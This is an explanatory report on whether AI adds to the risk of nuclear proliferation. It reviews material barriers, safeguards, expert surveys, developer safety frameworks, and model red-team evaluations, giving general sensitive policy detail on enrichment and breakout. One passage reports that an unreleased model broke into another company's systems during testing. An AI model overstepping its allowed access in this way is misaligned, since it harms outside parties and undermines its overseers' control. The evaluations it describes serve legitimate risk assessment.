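# Is the risk that AI spreads nuclear weapons underrated?

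## What does it take to get a nuclear weapon, and which parts could AI affect?

A nuclear weapon is an explosive device that gets its energy from splitting the nuclei of heavy atoms (uranium or plutonium) and, in larger weapons, also from fusing the nuclei of light ones. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States (the first to get them), the United Kingdom, France, China, Russia, Israel, Pakistan, India and North Korea (Chaudhry and Klein, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*). A tenth, South Africa, built a small arsenal and then dismantled it. Proliferation is the spread of these weapons to more states, and a good deal of international law since the 1960s is meant to prevent it.

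Much of the writing on AI and nuclear weapons is about existing arsenals, including the use of AI in early warning, command systems and the search for mobile missile launchers. This section is about whether AI could help someone without a bomb get one. According to most assessments, AI adds less to this risk than to biological or chemical risks, mainly because a bomb needs material that no software can supply. Whether that ranking is right depends on what steps are needed to get a bomb and who would find each of them hard.

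### The material

A bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Uranium is plentiful in the ground, but only about 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, the isotope a weapon needs. Enrichment raises that share, usually in centrifuges that spin a uranium gas at high speed. Fuel for power reactors typically contains less than 5 percent uranium-235 and weapons uranium about 90 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). Centrifuges can make both, so civil enrichment plants worry even people who don't object to civil nuclear power.

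Plutonium forms inside a reactor as the uranium fuel burns. Reprocessing chemically separates it from the spent fuel, so this route requires both a reactor and a reprocessing plant. The remaining route is to steal or illicitly buy material that somebody else has made.

*Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, calls fissile material the most significant technological barrier to building a weapon. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) describes producing it as "arguably the most resource-intensive and difficult step". Production takes a large plant, scarce equipment and a trained workforce, and it leaves traces that inspectors and satellites can find. By contrast, physicists first solved the problem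 of weapon design in the 1940s.

The scale of enrichment is less of a barrier than one might expect, though, because a plant too small to interest any electricity company could still be large enough to matter militarily. One of the 32 experts interviewed by Shaw and colleagues pointed out that a year's fuel for a single large power reactor takes 100,000 or more separative work units (SWU, the standard measure of how much enrichment a plant performs). That is many times what one weapon requires.

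Getting the fissile material is the main barrier for a beginner, but not for a state that has already largely overcome it, as Iran had by 2025. In May of that year the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that Iran would need "probably less than one week" to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. The estimate was so short because Iran had spent some two decades building centrifuges and had stockpiled partly enriched uranium. A State Department official had told the Congressional Research Service in 2022 that the other steps would take about a year.

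### Design, assembly and delivery

Once a state has the material, it still has to shape it into metal parts, combine them with explosive and electronic components developed separately, and fit the weapon to a delivery system. The Arms Control Association notes that this work is easier to hide than enrichment and that outsiders find progress harder to measure. Estimates for Iran reflect this difficulty. In 2023, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff gave a figure of "several months". An Israeli assessment leaked in 2020 gave about two years for the whole path to a bomb, including six months for the material. Neither estimate came with its assumptions.

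States have typically run several full-scale test explosions, mainly to perfect the smaller, lighter warheads that missiles need. A state can skip testing, but it must then rely on a device it has never seen work, and a single untested bomb is a weak deterrent. A government that wants to deter a distant enemy also needs a missile and a warhead that fits it, while a group that wants only one explosion can do without both.

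### Treaty, inspections and export controls

The legal obstacle is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which had all exploded a device before 1967. All other members promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons but keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy. Germany, for example, may enrich uranium for reactor fuel but may not build a bomb. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

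Safeguards are the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. An inspector may, for instance, seal a container of uranium and return later to check whether the seal has been broken. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The IAEA (2022) says in its safeguards glossary that absolute assurance is impossible, so it aims for credible assurance. Even credible assurance requires the inspected country's cooperation. The agency withdrew its inspectors from Iran after the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025, and in November 2026 Iran told it that talks on monitoring could not proceed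 under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

A standard safeguards agreement covers all of a state's peaceful nuclear material, whether or not the state has declared it, but inspectors can mostly visit only declared sites. The Additional Protocol, an optional supplement, gives inspectors wider access. By the IAEA's count, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had an Additional Protocol in force in mid-2025. Saudi Arabia has not signed one. Under its planned nuclear deal with the United States, inspectors could ask for access within a declared site at two hours' notice but could not make snap visits elsewhere, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*.

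Export controls are the licensing rules that supplier states place on sensitive goods. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal association of exporting countries, keep one list of items made specially for nuclear work and another of dual-use items, which ordinary industry also buys. For example, a firm in a member state may sell reprocessing equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if IAEA safeguards apply there.

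### Three kinds of actor

Some states with advanced civil nuclear programs have high fuel-cycle latency, meaning that their civil technology brings them close to being able to make a weapon. Japan is the usual example. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) counts 32 states that have, at one time or another, had an operating enrichment or reprocessing capability. In *Influence Without Arms*, the political scientist Fuhrmann distinguishes between levels of capability. According to Lodgaard's review of the book, 13 countries got as far as laboratory quantities of material between 1939 and 2012, ten more could make enough for at least one bomb but stopped there, and another ten built weapons. So about half of the states that could make enough material for a bomb chose not to arm, and technical barriers can't explain that choice.

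A state that can already produce fissile material must still decide to build a bomb, break or leave the NPT, and design and build the weapon. *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (Fuhrmann, 2026) says everyone understands that Germany, the Netherlands and Japan could build a bomb quickly. In a 2025 article for War on the Rocks, Fuhrmann estimated that a state with enrichment or reprocessing would need perhaps just a few months.

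Breakout is a state's move from civil or latent capability to making a weapon. The Council for a Livable World, an American arms control group, counts only North Korea as a case. This count is narrow because India's 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In policy debate, "breakout time" usually means the time a state needs to produce enough material for one bomb, but people often mistake it for the time needed to build a finished weapon.

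A weaker state that starts with almost nothing has to go through every stage. It must find specialists, build plants, and buy equipment covered by export controls, which probably requires covert procurement, meaning that it buys controlled goods while hiding the buyer or the purpose. Help from another state can shorten the process, and the state can settle for a crude device or skip testing. But it has to produce the fissile material itself unless someone is willing to supply it.

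The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation puts having enough fissile material first among the things a terrorist group would need, ahead of a working device. Beyond those, a non-state group can skip nearly everything a state wants from a weapon, including reliability, a stockpile and a missile. But few people expect such a group to run an enrichment plant, so it would have to steal or buy the material, and its chances depend heavily on how well others guard theirs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Security of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD)-Related Materials in the Iran Conflict*, the US Congress has since 1991 funded work to secure vulnerable stocks, first in the former Soviet Union and later elsewhere.

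### Which of this work AI can do

Each stage mixes four kinds of work, and AI bears on them very unequally.

| Stage | Information work | Engineering judgement | Organisation | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producing material | Reading published science, modelling, keeping accounts | Working out why a plant performs badly | Recruiting, funding and supplying a large workforce | Building plants and running them |
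| Stealing or buying material | Gathering and sifting information | Judging whether material on offer is genuine | Recruiting accomplices and keeping a plot secret | Taking and moving the material |
| Design and assembly | Calculation and simulation | Deciding whether an untested device would work | Keeping separate teams in step | Making and joining the parts |
| Delivery | Writing and checking software | Fitting a warhead to a missile | Bringing weapon builders and armed forces together | Building and flight-testing missiles |

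The AI models of late 2026 do much of what is in the first column well. They search, translate and summarise technical literature, write and correct software, and work through long chains of mathematics, often for hours with little supervision. The leading developers train their public models to refuse help with weapons, so a user may not get all the help a model is able to give.

AI can help with only part of engineering judgement. A model can list the likely causes of a fault and suggest which to test first, and it does best where a computer can check the answer within seconds. Testing an answer in a plant is slower and more expensive, and somebody has to run the plant and report honestly what happened. Much engineering skill is also tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down. An experienced machinist, for example, may hear that a cut is going wrong before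 any gauge shows it. Models can draft an organisation's plans and budgets, but they can't give it money, authority or loyal staff. People and machines still have to do the physical work. Software can drive a machine tool, but someone has to own the tool, supply it with material and repair it.

Uplift is how much more an actor can do with AI than without it. If someone learns from a model in a minute what they could have learned from a library book in an hour, the uplift is the 59 minutes saved, however alarming the information sounds. Germany would gain little because it has its own centrifuge engineers, while a state with few specialists could gain far more.

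Several experts interviewed by Shaw and colleagues feared that AI, together with advanced manufacturing, could make weapons-usable material easier to obtain, especially through secret enrichment. AI might also make tacit knowledge easier to acquire or help a research program avoid dead ends. The experts also stressed how hard it is to create and maintain a weapons enterprise. These are informed opinions about where AI might help, not measurements of how much it does.

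Help with one stage can raise a group's overall chance of getting a weapon, but the stages that stay hard limit how much. In an invented example, a group has a 1 in 100 chance of getting material and, once it has the material, a 1 in 5 chance of making a working device. Its overall chance is 1 in 500. An AI adviser that doubled the second chance would double the overall chance to 1 in 250, so AI could matter even though it can't supply uranium. But even perfect help with the device couldn't raise the overall chance above 1 in 100.

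For a state, time is the better measure. At the time of the 2015 nuclear deal, US intelligence assumed that Iran could produce material and do the weapon work in parallel. On that assumption, the slower task determines when Iran could have a weapon. Faster weapon work would have saved Iran months, while cutting its one week of enrichment to one day would have saved almost no time.

### Electricity for data centres

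AI could also affect proliferation without giving anybody technical help. Data centres use a lot of electricity, and a state might build reactors to supply them. More reactors mean more nuclear material, more trained staff and perhaps, later, a wish to enrich fuel at home. This risk would remain even if AI models refused every nuclear question. The existing tools for limiting it are safeguards, fuel supply contracts and the terms of reactor sales.

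The indirect claim also has weak points. A reactor does not enrich or reprocess anything, and a state can buy the fuel for it abroad. States also want nuclear power for reasons unrelated to computing; Saudi Arabia was planning reactors well before the current data-centre boom. DevelopmentAid's *IAEA confirms safeguards in place for 190 States in 2024* reports that the IAEA's workload is growing as more countries explore nuclear power, but blaming AI for a given plant would require showing that the state would not have built it otherwise.

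## Why do most assessments rank AI's nuclear risk below its biological and chemical risk?

Most assessments rank AI's nuclear risk below its biological and chemical risk because they hold that people who want a nuclear weapon mostly lack things other than information. AI is best at information work, so it should help most where a lack of information is what stops people. The fullest public version of this argument is in *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a study that the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency funded and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation published. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gives much the same reasons in its safety rules.

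### The premises of the ranking

The ranking rests mainly on the premise that would-be nuclear powers lack weapons-usable material more than they lack knowledge. Bajema and Zarka accept it and conclude that AI does not significantly reduce the overall cost or risk of a nuclear program. Biological weapons don't require anything like a uranium mine, because living organisms reproduce. The premise is very strong for a terrorist group but weaker for a state. Bajema and Zarka correctly write that AI can't produce uranium or plutonium, but it can't grow bacteria either. For a state, the risk depends on whether AI helps people build and run the plants that produce the material, and therefore on how much of the difficulty is engineering knowledge and how much is money, equipment and time.

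Nuclear facilities are also hard to hide, but a small biological laboratory looks like thousands of legitimate ones, and the treaty that bans biological weapons has no inspectorate like the IAEA. So even if AI saved a nuclear program a year of work, other governments might still notice in time to act. This argument assumes that detection will keep up with concealment. Bajema and Zarka raise the possibility that AI combined with robotics and 3D printing could shrink the footprint of production and help a program avoid detection.

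Another reason is the difference in available data. Machine learning works from examples, and Bajema and Zarka base their analysis on the point that today's AI can directly affect a part of weapons work only after someone has turned that part into data a computer can process. Biologists have done this with genomes, which they store and share as files. In the nuclear field, the basic science is public, but governments keep the details of weapon design secret, so few of them appear in the internet data used to train models.

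Two developments could weaken the data premise. A model that reasons well from physics may need fewer examples, and Bajema and Zarka accept that AI's role could "expand dramatically" if models master the basic laws of physics, chemistry and biology. Secret files can also leak, and the more weapons information governments digitise, the more AI-assisted hackers can steal. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, the company's Astra model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Governments usually keep weapons files on networks cut off from the internet, so this ability doesn't put the files within anyone's reach. But the secrecy of the data now depends more on computer security than it did when most of these assessments appeared.

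The last premise is that commercial demand for AI is stronger in biology and chemistry than in nuclear work. Drug companies, start-ups and universities pay for AI tools that design proteins, plan chemical syntheses and automate laboratories, and a tool that helps to make a medicine can sometimes help to make a poison. Nuclear work has few customers, strict regulators and slow procurement. Bajema and Zarka therefore expect the overlap between commercial AI and weapons work over the next decade to be greatest in chemistry and biology and much smaller in the nuclear sector. They are right about specialised tools but less clearly right about general ones, because software for running factories, predicting machine failures or designing parts for a 3D printer is already on sale to every industry.

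These premises are linked. If AI made it easier to build a small, secret enrichment plant, it would weaken the claims about both material and visibility. But a leak of secret design data would not make the material easier to obtain, so it would threaten the ranking much less than an advance in producing material would.

The premises also fit biology better than chemistry. Bajema and Zarka expect only "incremental gains" for chemical weapons, partly because traditional methods already work, which leaves little reason to innovate. If AI adds little to chemical risk, the case for ranking nuclear risk below it rests mostly on access to materials and equipment. Ordinary industry uses many of the chemicals and much of the equipment needed for chemical weapons, whereas plutonium isn't sold on the open market.

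### How AI developers classify nuclear risk

AI companies publish rules on which dangerous abilities they test for before releasing a model. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, put chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats in a single tracked category. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), released that April, kept biological and chemical abilities on the tracked list, along with cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but made nuclear and radiological abilities a "research category".

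For a tracked category, OpenAI measures the relevant ability in each major new model and sets thresholds in advance. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It then needs strong safeguards before release. OpenAI sets no such threshold for a research category, but promises to work on threat models and tests and to share summaries where it can. If a model turned out to help significantly with a nuclear threat, OpenAI's listed response is to heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government.

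OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk it creates meets all five criteria below. The company does not apply them one by one to nuclear weapons, so the right-hand column is an attempt to do so.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | How nuclear risk fares |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from the AI ability to severe harm | Easier to describe for a state than for a terrorist group |
| Measurable | Tests that closely follow the potential for harm | Doubtful, since OpenAI says full study needs a classified setting |
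| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Clearly met |
| Net new | An outcome that this actor could not achieve, at this scale or cost, with the tools of 2021 | Depends on the actor: nine states have the bomb already, but a weak state might gain |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or cannot repair | Clearly met |

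OpenAI gave three reasons for its 2025 decision: the expertise needed for a working weapon is extensive and classified, there are large physical barriers such as access to fissile material, and nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified context. The first two suggest that AI makes little difference, but the third suggests only that OpenAI can't tell how much difference it makes. A risk can fail the measurability test and still be large, so the decision is weaker evidence for the mainstream ranking than it looks. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse help with nuclear weapons and tests whether they do.

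OpenAI did not reverse the decision in anything it published between May and September 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May to show how the company complies with Californian and European law, puts nuclear risk back in one category with chemical, biological and radiological risk. It also sets a much lower threshold for serious harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. But the category has three tiers of model ability, and the upper two describe only biological and chemical threats. A model that gave a state substantial help with enrichment would have no obvious place above the bottom tier. OpenAI repeats its 2025 reasons almost word for word and says that it principally builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats.

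In August 2026 OpenAI announced a larger rewrite of its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI decided on the rewrite because an unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during testing, and because Astra seemed to be nearing the top threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists monitoring, alignment and security as the priorities and does not mention nuclear weapons. On September 1 the company was still judging Astra by the existing framework.

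By 2025, Google DeepMind and Anthropic both grouped nuclear risk with chemical, biological and radiological risk. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covered only biology among these when it first appeared in 2024. The company added the other three in February 2025, two months before OpenAI took nuclear risk off its tracked list. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had two thresholds for the category. The lower one concerned help to people with basic technical training, and the higher one concerned substantial help to moderately resourced state programs. The higher threshold suits nuclear weapons better than anything in OpenAI's scheme, because states are the actors most likely to turn technical advice into a bomb. But a shared category doesn't guarantee equal effort on each weapon, and how developers have tested their models matters more.

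The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review of the risks of advanced AI, also emphasizes chemistry and biology. *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, summarizes the report as finding that several leading developers had added restrictions to their models because they could not rule out that the models might help novices develop chemical or biological weapons. Focusing on novices makes sense for biology but little sense for nuclear weapons, because a novice without a state's backing has no way to make the fissile material. A test built around novices will tend to find little nuclear risk, however much AI might help governments.

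### The survey by Bajema and Zarka

Company rules record decisions but mostly leave out the evidence for them. Bajema and Zarka tried to gather evidence in a year-long study that looked five to ten years ahead and covered every stage from research to delivery. After a literature review and preliminary interviews, they sent specialists a survey of about 150 questions, some asking for ratings and others for written answers. They directed respondents to questions about the weapons they knew and let them skip any outside their field. Most core questions drew 20 to 42 answers on nuclear weapons, 29 to 53 on biological weapons and 17 to 34 on chemical weapons. Experts from government, universities and industry then discussed the results at a workshop and used forecasting methods to develop plausible scenarios.

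The nuclear findings appear under the heading "Efficiency, Not Accessibility", meaning that AI might help a nuclear program work faster or waste less, but would not make one possible for people who could not otherwise have had one. Most respondents thought that AI could help with simulation and other design calculations if good data were available. They expected modest gains from 3D printing and robotics, mainly in non-nuclear parts, and were sceptical about the most sensitive components. They thought AI could help tune an enrichment process and find faults, but that scarce data and the complexity of the work would limit how much it helped.

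The respondents broadly agreed that, for all three kinds of weapon, AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser", so those who already have expertise and money gain most. Many of the experts Bajema and Zarka interviewed said that anyone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably can't put the answers into practice. They also thought that risk analysts expect too much novelty from bad actors, who have usually stuck to methods they know.

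The results for biology were also modest. Most of the experts doubted that AI fundamentally changes the risk from less skilled groups, because growing and stabilising living organisms remains difficult. Bajema and Zarka write that AI may transform nuclear weapons development less than biological or chemical weapons development, but they describe a small change for nuclear weapons and only a somewhat larger one for the other two. Much of the public debate assumes a far wider gap.

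Their findings on nuclear weapons also suggest different beneficiaries. If AI mostly helps those who are already strong, the established nuclear powers should benefit most. Yet in their discussion of nuclear trends, Bajema and Zarka suggest that the effect may be greater for countries newly pursuing a weapon, because advanced states perfected their designs long ago. AI might help a newcomer sort through technical literature, automate error-prone manufacturing and find weak points in a supply chain. The two findings are compatible if AI most helps a state between these extremes, one that has enough engineers to use the advice but still has many technical problems to solve. The slogan about efficiency is less reassuring when applied to such a state, because AI might help a program succeed that would otherwise have failed through inefficiency.

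These findings are informed opinion. The study did not test whether engineers do better at a task with AI than without it. The samples are small, so if 20 people answered a question, one changed answer would move the result by five percentage points. Most respondents came from the United States and allied countries, and the project deliberately favoured people who advise or support governments. Bajema and Zarka defend this choice by saying there are few historical cases or datasets to analyse, which is fair. They report most of the results in phrases such as "most respondents agreed", which makes it hard to tell how strong the agreement was.

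The ranking could also reflect differences in temperament, because respondents answered questions in their own fields and mostly different people judged nuclear and biological weapons. A cautious group of nuclear engineers and an excitable group of biologists, or the reverse, could produce a ranking for that reason alone. Bajema and Zarka worry that the slow pace of the nuclear field can make its experts dangerously complacent about AI. The survey also dates from 2025 at the latest, when they still counted made-up answers among the main weaknesses of public AI models. They warn that rapid progress could quickly change their assessment.

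### The dissenters

Bajema and Zarka argue that writers on AI and biological weapons exaggerate the danger because they concentrate on what people could do and neglect what people want to do. The information needed to cause harm with biology has become easier to get over the past three decades, yet few non-state groups have acted on it. Bajema and Zarka say that neglecting intent may also leave other risks underexplored.

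Most of that concerns a different nuclear risk, so it offers little direct support for the view that the risk of AI spreading nuclear weapons is underrated. Bajema and Zarka develop the example of existing nuclear powers using AI in early warning and targeting, where an error could escalate a crisis. More attention to that problem would not help prevent another state from getting nuclear weapons.

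Others, including several of the experts Shaw and colleagues interviewed, worry about proliferation itself. David Allison and Stephen Herzog have modelled a race between technologies that help proliferators and technologies that detect them. In the Bulletin, Herzog and four co-authors cite research suggesting that AI may "eventually" help proliferators past the bottlenecks to a bomb, and add that it could expose nuclear staff and facilities to combined cyber, physical and information attacks. The word "eventually" makes the first claim compatible with everything Bajema and Zarka's respondents said about the next five to ten years.

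The most organised dissent began in April 2026, when the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research institute, brought more than 100 experts to the Asilomar Conference Grounds in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to agree on limits for early genetic engineering. The 2026 meeting started the Asilomar Process, which is meant to bring AI developers together with weapons experts. Herzog and colleagues argue that companies usually learn of serious new risks long before governments can respond, but have often not restricted their own profitable models. They want a permanent forum where developers and outside experts decide together which AI abilities need limits.

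In June the organisers published seven principles, set out by Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*. Several bear on proliferation:

- Developers should assess, before release, whether a model lowers practical barriers to getting or using nuclear or biological weapons.
- Those who use AI to monitor nuclear activity should protect their models, so that proliferators can't learn from them how to evade detection.
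- Governments that restrict dangerous abilities should also reduce the incentives that make states want weapons.
- Nuclear sites need defences against AI-assisted attacks, including attempts to steal material.

To follow the first of these, OpenAI would have to resume something close to what it stopped doing in 2025, when it removed nuclear risk from its tracked list. The principles give nuclear and biological weapons equal prominence throughout, and in that sense they depart from the usual practice of treating biology as the main case. But they include no estimate of either risk and no argument that the two are equal. The conference secretariat adopted them after the discussions, so they are not a joint statement by the 100 participants.

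The two camps also have institutional ties. Bajema works at the James Martin Center, which convened the Asilomar meeting and helped to found the Vienna Center that published the 2025 study. Much of the public debate about AI and nuclear proliferation therefore takes place within a small circle of institutions, and agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected institutions would be.

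Governments have said little about the matter. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, which again concerns existing arsenals. At the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Herzog and colleagues, negotiators removed specific language on AI-related nuclear risks from the final draft of the outcome document. The deletion is weak evidence of how most members view AI's role in proliferation, because review conferences work by consensus, so a few objections can block a passage that most members support, and "AI-related nuclear risks" also covers command systems. Still, the draft gave the treaty's members no agreed text on AI to build on.

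### Three meanings of "underrated"

People who call the nuclear risk underrated can mean quite different things, and evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

People who call the risk underrated may mean that AI is more likely to help someone get a nuclear weapon than most assessments suppose. Testing this claim would require asking, for each step towards a bomb, how much AI helps, whom it helps, and whether that step was what held the program back. The claim is hard to prove because hardly anyone in the mainstream gives a number. Bajema and Zarka write that AI doesn't "significantly" reduce the cost and risk of a nuclear program, which could allow for a rise of a tenth in the chance of success, or of a hundredth. Allison and Herzog's work and the fears of Shaw and colleagues' interviewees mainly concern this sense of "underrated".

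People who call the nuclear risk underrated may instead mean that the ranking is wrong, and that AI adds at least as much to nuclear danger as to biological or chemical danger. Evidence about nuclear weapons alone can't settle this, because the claim compares the three risks. If analysts underestimate all three by the same proportion, their estimate of the nuclear risk is too low but the ranking is still right.

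The ranking also depends on the measure used. Most assessments compare uplift, but a government might care more about expected harm, which is the added probability of an attack multiplied by the damage. Suppose, for illustration, that AI raises the yearly chance of a chemical attack that kills 100 people by 1 in 100, and the yearly chance of a nuclear explosion that kills 100,000 by 1 in 50,000. The added chance of the chemical attack is 500 times larger, but it adds one expected death a year, while the nuclear explosion adds two. Nuclear risk could therefore rank below chemical risk on uplift but above it on expected harm. This argument is weaker for biological risk, because a pandemic could kill more people than a single nuclear bomb.

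Or they may mean that the risk gets too little attention for its size. This could be true even if the mainstream has the probability and the ranking right, since the lesser of two risks can still deserve more work than it gets. This is the claim that Bajema and Zarka come closest to making, and the one the Asilomar principles fit best. OpenAI's tiers also support it, because the company defines in detail what a worrying biological ability would look like but has published no equivalent for a nuclear one.

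However, nuclear weapons already receive far more official attention than biological ones, from the IAEA, export-control officials and intelligence agencies, and some government work on AI and nuclear weapons is bound to be secret. An AI company may therefore fill a larger gap by spending its next million dollars on biology. Yet the existing nuclear institutions developed around materials and equipment, and few of them can examine an unreleased AI model. The claim that AI's nuclear risk gets too little attention is right if even one neglected project, such as testing models on the problems of a struggling state program, would cost little compared with the risk it might reveal.

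## How well have AI systems been tested for nuclear weapons help?

AI companies have published little about how much their models could help someone get a nuclear weapon. OpenAI described an evaluation in some detail in December 2024. The US government has tested Anthropic's models since 2024, but neither the government nor Anthropic publishes the results.

Companies publish many tests of biological risk and few of nuclear risk, so the nuclear risk may look lower partly because they have looked for it less. This supports an argument that the nuclear risk is underrated. Trials that found little danger would give a developer good reason to call the risk low. Without them, it has only general reasoning about how hard it is to get uranium and build factories. The missing evidence makes the estimate less certain, but it doesn't show that the risk is high.

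### How secrecy limits testing

Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about designing nuclear weapons or producing weapons-usable material is secret from the moment it exists, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret", and the government maintains that the rule applies to private citizens too.

Secrecy makes it hard to test a model for nuclear weapons help. An examiner needs to know the right answer, and telling an engineer without a security clearance that the model got it right would itself confirm a secret. A company can therefore test a model on what is in textbooks, but only people with clearances can check whether it has worked out something that isn't. The tests that companies can't run become more important as models get better at reasoning from basic physics.

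### OpenAI's test of o1

OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), a report on the abilities and safety tests of its then-new model o1, gives one of the fullest public accounts of testing an AI system for nuclear weapons help. Newer models have long since overtaken o1. OpenAI recruited nine specialists with experience in industry and government and gave them a version of o1 that it had not trained to refuse dangerous requests. The specialists tried to get help with steps towards a nuclear or radiological weapon (one that spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion) and rated the risk of each conversation.

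The specialists held 42 conversations, of which 32 ended up rated Low and 10 Medium. Four were first rated High, but other experts reviewed them and lowered all four ratings. The release version refused every prompt rated Medium or High, and OpenAI rated it Low overall.

The ten Medium ratings are more informative than the overall one. Under OpenAI's rules at the time, Medium meant that the model gave meaningfully better help to people who were already experts in a relevant field. Terrorist groups rarely have such experts, but state programs have many. The overall rating also depended on refusals, which protect only against people who use the model through OpenAI. A government can download another developer's model and run it on its own computers, so a model's capabilities matter more than its refusals when the user is a state.

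OpenAI also used two sets of multiple-choice questions by Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One had 222 questions on nuclear engineering, mostly on topics that matter for non-proliferation, and o1 beat the older GPT-4o by 20 percent. The other had 87 questions that required expert or tacit knowledge, and o1 scored 70 percent. That score is hard to interpret because OpenAI reported no human result for comparison, though it did report a median expert score of 57 percent on a similar set of biology questions. Most of the topics in the 87-question set concerned matters such as radioactive sources and sabotage, and only two dealt directly with making a nuclear explosive.

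Multiple-choice questions are an odd way to test tacit knowledge, because a model that can pick the right answer from a list might still be unable to help an engineer whose machine has failed for an undocumented reason.

OpenAI acknowledged these limits. It used no classified information and concluded that, as far as it could test, the released model "cannot meaningfully assist" in developing nuclear or radiological weapons. It said a comprehensive evaluation would require working with the US Department of Energy, which owns the country's weapons laboratories. Four months later, it stopped tracking nuclear risk, partly for this reason.

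### What companies published in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, from February, says the company runs no nuclear or radiological evaluations of its own. It relies on the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the American nuclear arsenal. The NNSA shares only "high-level metrics and guidance" with Anthropic, which doesn't publish the results. Anthropic wrote almost exactly the same thing about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

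Yet in the February card, Anthropic did judge that Opus 4.6 fell short of the company's higher threshold, which is for help to state programs, including nuclear ones. The detailed evidence was all about biology, so outsiders have to take the nuclear part of that judgment on trust. Anthropic also warned that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult".

In the same month, Anthropic narrowed its main safety policy. Its *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new version, covers four categories of catastrophic risk: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by AI models, and automated research. The company says it chose a small number of especially salient risks. The list no longer includes nuclear weapons, not even help to state programs.

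Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. Its weapons evaluations cover chemistry and biology, and none of its section headings mentions nuclear weapons. The category for automated research could still cover some nuclear help, because Anthropic lists weapons development among the fields where such automation would be dangerous. But a model reaches that category's threshold only if it can fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams, and Anthropic judges this by progress in AI research. A model could help a mediocre state nuclear program a lot well before it reached that threshold.

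In a separate framework published to comply with Californian law, Anthropic still describes how it assesses and reduces radiological and nuclear threats. Google DeepMind's safety framework also includes nuclear risk. These frameworks list the risks a company promises to assess, so outsiders can't learn from them how a particular model performed.

OpenAI's newer material gives nuclear weapons little prominence. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with the seven points the company considers most important about the safety of the launch, none of which concerns nuclear weapons. OpenAI assembled a fixed set of hostile prompts on biology, violence and cybersecurity to test whether users could trick Astra into giving dangerous help. The company's rules set no nuclear threshold against which it could report results.

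### Testing by the US government

The NNSA is the obvious body to fill this gap in testing because its staff can legally know the answers. Its partnership with Anthropic began in February 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the agency's experts started red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet that April, trying to make it misbehave, and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a leading AI model in a top secret environment.

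Outsiders can infer almost nothing from the NNSA's silence about its findings, since it would probably stay silent whether or not it had found a serious problem. They can infer slightly more from Anthropic's behaviour. The company runs filters that check conversations as they happen to guard against biological weapons. By August 2025 it had also added a filter for nuclear weapons, but this was experimental and monitored only a percentage of conversations. Anthropic would presumably have done more if the NNSA had warned it that Claude gave serious help with a bomb. The limited monitoring is therefore weak evidence that the risk was low in mid-2025, when models were much less capable than those of late 2026.

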